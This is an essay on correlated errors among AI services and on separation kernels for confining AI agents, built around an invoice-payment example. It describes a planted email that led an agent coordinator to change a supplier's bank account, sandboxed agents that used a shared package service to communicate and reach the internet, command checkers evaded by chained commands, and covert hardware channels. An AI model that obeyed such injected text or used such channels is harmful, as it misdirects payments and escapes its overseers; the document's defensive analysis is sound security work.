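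The correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine β. Suppose three services are each wrong half the time, and any two of them have independent errors. In one arrangement, either none of the three is wrong or exactly two are, so they are never all wrong together. In another, either exactly one is wrong or all three are, and the four possible combinations are equally likely, so all three are wrong a quarter of the time. The errors of any two services have the same joint distribution in both arrangements.

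Chen found that a standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted a β of 2.3 percent for the mathematics problems, less than half the observed figure. The observed figure is uncertain because it rests on 17 problems, and its 95 percent interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 percent.

One possible explanation is a set of questions that defeats every model at once. Suppose 3 percent of invoices involve a tax rule that changed after all the models were trained, and every model gets those wrong. On the rest, each model errs independently 10 percent of the time. The probability that all *m* models are wrong is then

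0.03 + 0.97 × 0.1ᵐ.

This gives 12.7 percent for one model, about 4.0 percent for two and 3.1 percent for three. A fourth model would make almost no difference, because the figure cannot fall below 3 percent.

The form of the question also affects whether every model gets it wrong. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 models got wrong. When models had to write their own answers to 79 questions from the same collection, all of them failed on 10. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will often guess correctly. A planner that has to write down a tax rate has no list of options to guess from. However, five language models graded the written answers, and these graders may have shared some errors too.

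The ceiling applies only to methods that choose among the models' answers. A service that looks up the current tax rate can give an answer that none of the models gave.

### Remedies that change the correlation

Using different models reduces the correlation between their errors, but often not by enough to matter. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five sets of true and false claims. For this comparison they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that labels a claim true or false from a model's internal activity rather than its written answer. The average correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but the share of false claims classified as true for both models was almost the same, at 9.8 and 8.9 percent. With a second type of probe, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35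 across them, while the share of these common errors was slightly higher across families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4.

The formula shows why the benefit is so small. When the reader's error rate is 10 percent and the planner's is 5 percent, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from about 2.9 to 2.2 percent. If switching to a different model means using a planner that accepts 8 percent of false claims instead of 5, shared errors return to 2.9 percent.

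Differences between pairs were much larger than the difference between families. Gorbett and colleagues found shared error rates from 0.5 to 29 percent across pairs and datasets. A company would therefore do better to measure a particular pair's shared error rate on its own kind of work than to infer it from the two brand names.

Diversity helps more reliably when the models are about equally good. Chen compared votes among three different models of similar accuracy with votes among three answers from the single best model. The different models scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average, and scored higher in all 60 splits of the data. On a mathematics test, their 2.0-point advantage was not statistically significant. But across all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models of unequal quality, voting scored an average of 10 points below the group's best member on hard questions.

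Giving the two services different evidence can reduce the correlation much further because it can remove the common cause of their errors. If the planner looks up the rate in the tax authority's current list while the reader relies on its training, outdated training data can no longer mislead both. The planner may still make mistakes, such as choosing the wrong category of goods, but for different reasons than the reader.

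The evidence has to come from a source that doesn't share the misconception. Phoning the supplier is a good way to confirm a bank account, but it wouldn't reveal the wrong tax rate, because that mistake came from the supplier. In mathematics, a proof checker can provide evidence that doesn't depend on what any model learned.

### Remedies that only lower error rates

A more accurate service makes fewer shared errors even if its errors are just as correlated with the other's. If the reader's error rate falls from 10 to 5 percent and ρ stays at 0.36, shared errors fall from about 2.9 to 2.0 percent, a bigger gain than changing the model family gave in the earlier calculation. The gain may be smaller if ρ rises with accuracy, as it may, since Kim and colleagues found that better models agree more on their mistakes.

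Gorbett and colleagues observed a gain of this kind when they compared probes with the models' own yes-or-no answers. After they adjusted the answers so that both methods accepted equally many claims, the shared error rate was 13.3 percent for the answers and 9.1 percent for the probes. Almost all of the difference came from the product *p*₁*p*₂, which was smaller for the probes because they were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers.

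Giving both services the same reference list also makes each one err less often, but a wrong rate in the list will now cause the same error in both. In Yu and colleagues' tests of agent teams, errors in a shared input did far more harm than errors in one agent's input.

Testing before deployment can remove errors of either kind, but it may miss the shared ones. Knight and Leveson cite a later study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind joint failures. They suggest that people who write tests may make the same mistakes as people who write programs. If the employee who prepares the company's test invoices believes that all goods are taxed at 25 percent, both services will pass.

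### Consistency tests

A consistency test checks for contradictions, so it doesn't need an answer key. The company asks each service separately about two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A service that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two services each accept both statements, they must have made the same error.

Gorbett and colleagues illustrate what this test misses with 100 such pairs. Suppose two services both accept the false statement in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The test detects these 6. In the other 4, both services accept the false statement and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a *shared flip*. Their answers to these 4 are consistent, so the test can't distinguish them from correct answers.

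In the experiments, the test could detect 30 to 78 percent of joint errors for the models' adjusted answers, depending on the dataset, and 5 to 77 percent for the probes. This share tends to be lowest for services that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones a company would most like to use. The test doesn't change the correlation, and it reduces the number of shared errors that get through only if the company holds the payments it flags.

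The tax error is a shared flip. The reader and the planner both say that the goods are taxed at 25 percent and that no other rate applies. If 25 percent were the correct rate, two services that knew it would give the same answers. Gorbett and colleagues proved that no analysis of such answers can distinguish shared error from shared knowledge without a further assumption or knowledge of which statements are true, so someone has to look up the rate to find the error.

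## What a partitioning kernel for AI services would have to guarantee

Partitions, checkers, origin labels and measurements of shared error each deal with part of the invoice problem. A partitioning kernel for AI services would have to make them work together, and its designers would have to decide how much of that work the kernel should do. Security researchers faced a similar choice around 1980, and some concluded that a kernel should do very little.

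### Separation and mediation

When Rushby wrote *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981), designers of military computers often built security rules into the kernel. A common rule let information flow from lower classifications to higher ones but never back. The paper explains why this caused trouble even for printing. The program that manages the print queue has to read files of every classification, so it runs at the highest one. It should delete an unclassified file after printing it, but the rule forbids a highly classified program to alter anything unclassified. Designers exempted such programs from the rule, and then had to verify those programs as well as the kernel.

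The ACCAT Guard, which screened messages between two systems, had a worse version of this problem. It had to pass messages both ways, with an officer reviewing everything that left the more secret system, but its kernel only allowed messages into that system. The designers wrote programs exempt from this rule to carry the reviewed messages, and verifying those programs took far more resources than planned.

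Rushby's alternative was to imagine each component on its own machine, with wires only where the design needs them, and then use a *separation kernel* to reproduce that arrangement on one computer. Small trusted components on the channels apply the security policy, and the kernel contains none of it. Rushby and Randell's *A Distributed Secure System* (1983) called these two jobs *separation* and *mediation*, and criticised earlier designs for making one kernel do both. Its mediators are *reference monitors*, which check every access that a program attempts against a list of what its user may do. The idea came from an earlier panel report.

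In the invoice system, the kernel would keep the reader and the planner apart, and a checker in its own partition would compare each record with the company's order. If the company changed its payment rules, it would have to change the checker but not the kernel.

### The encryption controller

Rushby (2008), in *Separation and Integration in MILS*, applied this division to his example of an encryption device, here placed between a private network and a public one. MILS is an approach to secure design that began as an acronym for "multiple independent levels of security". The device must never send unencrypted data to the public network, apart from the headers that the switches there have to read. It has four components:

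- The *red* component receives a message from the private network and splits it into header and data.
- The *crypto* component receives the data from red and encrypts everything it passes on.
- The *bypass* receives the header from red. It passes on only what looks like a header, and only at low bandwidth.
- The *black* component joins the header to the encrypted data and sends the result to the public network.

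If one ordinary program did all this, the designers would have to trust all of it, along with its operating system. After the split, red and black can be large, faulty or even malicious, because no channel connects them directly. The designers only have to trust the crypto, the bypass, and the kernel and hardware beneath them.

The bypass cannot verify that something that looks like a header really is one. A malicious red component could also encode secret data in its choice of valid destinations. If the bypass passes ten headers a second and red can freely choose 16 bits of each, red can leak 160 bits per second. At that rate, a one-megabyte document would take about 14 hours to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take less than two seconds. Rushby's policy for the whole device is therefore that "very little" of the data, rather than none, should get out unencrypted.

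The kernel guarantees that data can pass from red to black only through the crypto and the bypass, but not that the bypass filters headers correctly. If the bypass accepted everything, data would leak even though the kernel still behaved as proved. Similarly, the kernel can force every record through the invoice checker, but an approved record can still be wrong if the order it matches is wrong.

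Designers also have to declare the messages that go backwards. If the reader sends records faster than the planner can handle them, some will be lost unless the planner can signal the reader to wait. That signal needs its own channel, which in the invoice system should carry only "ready" or "wait", because free text sent back to the reader would let a false claim recirculate.

Separation lets engineers reason about one component at a time. Suppose the checker guarantees that every approved amount matches the order as long as nobody tampers with the orders, and the purchasing system guarantees that nobody does. Together, these guarantees imply that every approved amount is one the company agreed to. This holds only if there is no hidden route into the order database, which the kernel must ensure.

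### Seven guarantees

For AI services, the kernel and the trusted components around it would need to provide seven guarantees between them:

| Guarantee | What enforces it | What it assumes | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Services affect each other only through declared channels, and share no context or stored memory that the design does not declare | The separation kernel, plus software that starts a fresh context for each job | Correct hardware and configuration, and no useful timing channels | Proof for the kernel, tests for the rest |
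| 2. No message avoids its checker | The map of channels, which the kernel enforces | A map that includes every shared service | Proof from the map, tests that the map is complete |
| 3. Origin labels survive model calls and storage | Software outside the model, and storage where services cannot change labels | Correct labels at the source | Proof for the tracking rules |
| 4. Unauthorised content cannot choose actions | Checks on labels or program types before each action | A policy that correctly states who may authorise what | Proof for the mechanism, tests for the policy |
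| 5. Trust in data rises only at logged points that state the check | One program with the sole right to raise trust | A check that bears on the claim | Proof that no other route exists, tests of each check |
| 6. The company can trace a false claim and withdraw its effects, except for irreversible acts | A record of what each output depended on, and a delay before effects become final | A complete record | Tests with planted errors |
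| 7. The company knows the common causes behind services it uses as independent checks, and has measured their error correlation | The company's own rules, since no kernel can enforce this | Test cases that resemble real work | Measurement only |

### Channels and checkers

Rushby's 1981 paper gives a way to prove that no undeclared channel exists between two components. One component writes to a shared object X, and the other reads from it. The method replaces X with two separate objects, one for each component, which amounts to cutting the wire between them. If the components are then completely isolated, X was their only channel.

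*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) builds an invoice team much like the one in this example. One agent reads email, one checks invoices, one approves payments, one makes them, and a coordinator divides up the work. Each agent and tool has its own partition on seL4, the kernel that Murray and colleagues verified. An agent can use a tool only if it holds a *capability*, an unforgeable reference to an object together with the right to use it. One file lists all the partitions and channels, and nobody can change them after the system starts. A program can therefore examine the whole team before the system starts.

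Alhindi used this to extend Meta's "Rule of Two". Under that rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted input (*U*), it can reach private data (*P*), or it can change something or send something out (*C*). Let R(*U*) be all the agents that untrusted text can reach through any chain of channels, and R(*P*) all the agents that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if

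some agent in both R(*U*) and R(*P*) also has the property *C*.

The agents broke the rule as a team, although each one obeyed it individually. The invoice agent wrote notes in a shared ledger that the approval and payment agents could read, so text from an email could reach them through those notes. A checker on the direct links between agents would have missed that route.

Alhindi sent the team of agents an email that told any AI assistant to change a supplier's bank account. The instruction reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the account in 7. The team had already approved the invoices with the old account, so no money was lost, but the next payment would have gone to the account now on file. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small parser that contained no language model and returned only four fields. In another 40 runs, the instruction reached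 no agent. A parser works only when an ordinary program can find the fields, so it may not work on scanned invoices. The test used only one attack email and one small model, GPT-4o-mini.

A map of channels can be wrong about a service assumed to be harmless. In the 2026 OpenAI incident, agents in separate sandboxes could all download software packages from a shared service. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, they used its writable storage to communicate with each other and got it to make internet requests for them. Hardware can provide undeclared channels too. Rushby describes a partition that empties the processor's shared cache to signal a 1 and leaves it alone to signal a 0.

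Checkers that inspect commands as text are also easy to evade. Zhou and colleagues, who proposed language-based agent control, cite a March 2026 fault in the coding assistant Claude Code. When several commands were joined together, it checked only the first against its list of forbidden commands. To avoid this problem, *Kairos* (2026) moves the checker to the edge of a virtual machine, which all network traffic and all changes to the working files must cross. It can therefore treat a tool call and a script that the agent wrote as the same event. The checker does not cover the virtual machine's own system files, which hold the agent's tools and credentials.

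Some projects prove properties of the policy. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) writes policies in Lean and proves that they imply broader rules, such as no network access after an agent has read a sensitive file. Its policies can depend on earlier steps, so a policy could also keep a running total of payments. But a proof about a policy doesn't establish that every action reaches the program that applies it. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) uses Lean to check its formal derivations, but explicitly assumes that monitoring in the deployed system is complete.

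### Labels and authority

To keep labels on stored data, the system needs a rule for what each label covers. Suppose a conversation contains a user's preference, which is trusted and public, a private email, which is trusted and secret, and a web page, which is untrusted and public. If one label covers the whole conversation, everything the agent remembers from it becomes untrusted and secret, including the preference. AgentKernel, the design by Zou and colleagues, instead identifies which parts of the conversation support each memory and bases the memory's label on those parts.

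This makes stored memories much more usable but weakens the guarantee. Zou and colleagues concede that an attacker could write text that blurs the boundary between sources, causing a memory to be labeled as more trusted than it should be. Using one label for the whole conversation avoids that risk, so it is the better choice for a memory such as a supplier's bank account.

*PerMIT* (2026) uses Lean to prove integrity theorems for long-term agent memory. The proofs are about a formal model of the system, and Lean does not check that the model matches the paper's design. One case, in which the system stores lasting copies from an operation that it later aborts, has only a pen-and-paper proof.

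The fourth guarantee, that unauthorised content cannot determine actions, has coarse and fine versions. Alhindi tested a coarse one on AgentDojo by giving each agent capabilities only for the functions its task needed. Attacks succeeded in 7 percent of runs, compared with 48 percent when the agent could use every function. The attacks that still succeeded used only permitted functions. About half of them paid the attacker through the payment function, which the agent needed to pay a bill.

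The capabilities seem to have reduced task completion only a little, but the evidence is weak. Without an attack, agents completed 58 percent of tasks with limited functions and 68 percent with all of them. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the test could easily have missed a real reduction. Alhindi also took the permitted functions from the benchmark's solutions, which a company wouldn't have for new tasks.

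Language-based agent control, which type-checks the programs that an agent writes, is finer-grained. A program may start further agents, but they inherit its restrictions and can only add to them. In the version that Zhou and colleagues tested against attacks, an agent that reads untrusted data also drops to the privileges of the data's source. To simulate the worst case, they made every agent that read an injected instruction carry it out. None of the 735 attacks on each of four models succeeded with the policies on, compared with 16 to 42 percent with them off. But the policies reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 67–76 percent to 40–48 percent.

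### Raising trust

An endorsement log is useful only if it records which check was performed. *From Craft to Kernel* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Arbiter-K, a kernel built for existing agents. It labels everything a model produces as tainted, and a step called VERIFY can clear the label after a person approves the data or a deterministic check succeeds. Separately, the kernel can choose how closely to examine an action, with options ranging from simple pattern matching, through small and large language models, to human review. A log that recorded all of these only as "verified" would make semantic laundering easier.

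The log also has to record who acted. In Alhindi's system, the kernel labels each call with the calling partition's ID number, which the caller cannot change. If the invoice agent claims to be the approval agent, the log still records the invoice agent.

A kernel can use a record of actions to check a model's claims about what it did, without any outside evidence. AgentKernel's design compares these claims with the tool calls the model actually made. If the reader reports that it looked up the supplier's account but the record contains no lookup, the report is false, whatever the supplier's account turns out to be. Few semantic errors are this easy for a kernel to detect, because most claims concern the world outside the computer.

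### Withdrawing a false claim

Suppose the company discovers on Friday that a supplier's account number has been false since Monday. It has to find every decision that used the number. As with labels, anything in a model's context may have affected its decision, so the record has to list everything each model read. If the planner worked all week in one long context, every payment after Monday is in doubt. Starting a fresh context for each invoice would limit the doubt to payments whose contexts contained that number.

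Effects are easier to undo before they are final. *Kairos* writes an agent's file changes to a separate layer and leaves the original files untouched, so deleting the layer would undo the changes. A company can't delete a completed bank transfer, but it could hold each day's payments until the evening. If someone found an error by the afternoon, the company could then cancel the payment before any money was sent.

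Published tests provide little evidence of how well this works. Arbiter-K records which steps depend on which others, and when it blocks a step, it returns an explanation so that the agent can continue. Wen and colleagues measured how much earlier work a blocked run could keep. In two benchmarks, the text before the blocked step averaged 58 and 74 percent of a full run. This shows that an agent need not start over, but not that the system can undo a false claim's effects after they have spread. A company could test that directly by planting a false account number and checking whether the trace finds every payment that used it.

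### Services that check each other

Alhindi's team separates the power to approve a payment from the power to make one, so no agent can pay anyone on its own. But separating these capabilities doesn't make the agents' judgements independent. All the agents run on the same model, so the second may accept the same false invoice as the first.

AgentKernel passes incoming text through four filters. Zou and colleagues argue that evading one doesn't help an attacker evade the others, because each examines something different, but they don't measure this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers designed a separate attack for each of two safeguards and combined them to get past both. Even if the filters do fail independently under attack, the reader and the planner could still share a belief about tax.

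The company would therefore have to keep its own list of what its services share, including models, instructions and reference data. It would also need to measure how often they fail together on invoices with known answers.

### The four invoices

With all seven guarantees in place, the company would have different levels of protection against the four errors.

Comparing the figure with the order stops the misread €12,500. If the company has no order, the €5,000 limit only caps the loss from a misread figure.

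The labels stop the white text more reliably, because the decision to pay and the account must both come from trusted sources. But a new supplier has no account on file, so the company has to endorse one, and the protection then depends on how the company checked that account.

The net price that the planner treats as gross can pass every control, including the comparison with the order. If the order lists the goods at €1,000 before tax, the record matches the order, and the checker approves a payment that is €250 too small. The company can prevent this by replacing "amount" with separate fields for net price, tax and total, but only after someone notices that the services use the word differently.

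The wrong tax rate also goes undetected. The list of common causes would show that both services rely on one model and that neither consults the current rates. That is a good reason not to count the planner's recalculation as an independent check, but the list wouldn't block the payment.

### Proposed kernels for AI agents

The published designs cover different parts of the list, and the evidence for them varies a great deal:

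| Proposal | What it addresses | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 agent team (Alhindi) | Declared channels, unavoidable checks, permitted functions | Existing kernel proofs, AgentDojo tests, 40 runs of each invoice team | No origin labels, so it cannot judge a payment's details |
| AgentKernel (Zou and colleagues) | Unavoidable checks, labels, limits on actions | Arguments from the design | Proofs left to later work |
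| Language-based agent control (Zhou and colleagues) | Labels, control of actions | A proof about well-typed programs, 735 worst-case attacks per model | Fewer tasks completed |
| Arbiter-K (Wen and colleagues) | Checks on actions, labels, endorsement, records of dependence | Replays of 1,914 unsafe steps | No proof, and attackers who could not adapt |

None of the four measures how often the services it runs make the same mistake.

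Alhindi's system has the strongest foundation, but the prototype doesn't have all of that foundation's guarantees. It runs on an emulated processor, in a configuration that the seL4 proofs don't cover, and nobody has yet finished verifying the software that sets up the partitions.

AgentKernel covers the most ground with the least evidence. Its most convincing feature is a rule for combining permissions. The developer, the operator and the current situation each allow some set of actions, and the agent may take only those that appear in all three sets:

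*S*(effective) = *S*(developer) ∩ *S*(operator) ∩ *S*(context).

An agent that delegates work cannot give the new agent any permission it lacks itself, so a careless operator cannot give an agent more power than the developer allowed.

Arbiter-K blocked 93 percent of unsafe steps on the agent OpenClaw, compared with 6 percent for OpenClaw's own rules. The share of harmless steps allowed fell only from 93 to 89 percent. But Wen and colleagues replayed recorded attacks up to the dangerous step and checked whether the system blocked it, so no attacker could respond to the new defence. One set of rules, the "unary gate", also blocked 93 percent by itself, so the test doesn't show whether tracking the connections between steps stopped any further attacks.

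### Is "kernel" the right word?

One objection is that the comparison with operating systems is misleading. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a contradiction in building agents by applying the habits of deterministic software to a probabilistic processor. The same prompt can produce different outputs, and no set of tests can cover every path the model might take.

This objection fails against a separation kernel, which has never relied on the software it confines being predictable. A language model that behaves differently every time is no harder to confine than a malicious program. Rushby left the red and black components completely untrusted, and Murray and colleagues assumed in their seL4 proof that every program outside the kernel is malicious.

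The objection is much stronger against a design that puts a language model inside the trusted part. One of AgentKernel's input filters is a language model, and another model checks whether ambiguous actions fit the user's intentions. Zou and colleagues accept that the input filter will make mistakes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues more generally that such a component has no precise specification, so nobody can prove that it applies the intended policy. Calling it part of the kernel also repeats the confusion that Rushby criticised in 1981, because a proof about separation then seems to cover the model's judgement as well.

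Some uses of the word "kernel" describe something different. *From Craft to Constitution* (2025), an earlier design in the same line as Arbiter-K, proposes a "kernel-as-governor" that controls the steps inside one agent. The paper compares this kernel with the software that runs Java programs, and places it inside the agent's own process. That may be a good way to organise an agent, but Zou and colleagues point out that code in the same process can, in principle, bypass such controls. Arbiter-K is also larger than a separation kernel needs to be. It has 28,914 lines of Python, while a separation kernel needs only a few thousand lines of code, according to Rushby's 2008 report.

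The other half of the objection, that an agent's tasks are not fixed in advance, is harder to answer. A phone app does roughly the same job every day, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. A general assistant gets a new job with every request, and may discover halfway through that it needs another permission. If a person writes its permissions beforehand, they will probably be too broad. If a language model writes them for each request, the kernel will enforce whatever mistakes the model makes.

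*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states that correctly translating a user's words into a formal policy would require the two to agree on every action in every situation the agent could reach. No program can check this exactly, because the words are ambiguous. At best, there could be a limit on how far the two diverge, and finding one is still an open problem.

Permissions that can only be narrowed help with part of this. The company can fix an upper limit by hand, and a model can then choose a narrower set for each request. A bad choice may stop the work or leave the agent with more power than the job needs, but never more than the limit allows. This arrangement suits the invoice system well because the company knows in advance which actions its three services need. An assistant that might have to do almost anything would need a limit so high that it would stop few attacks.
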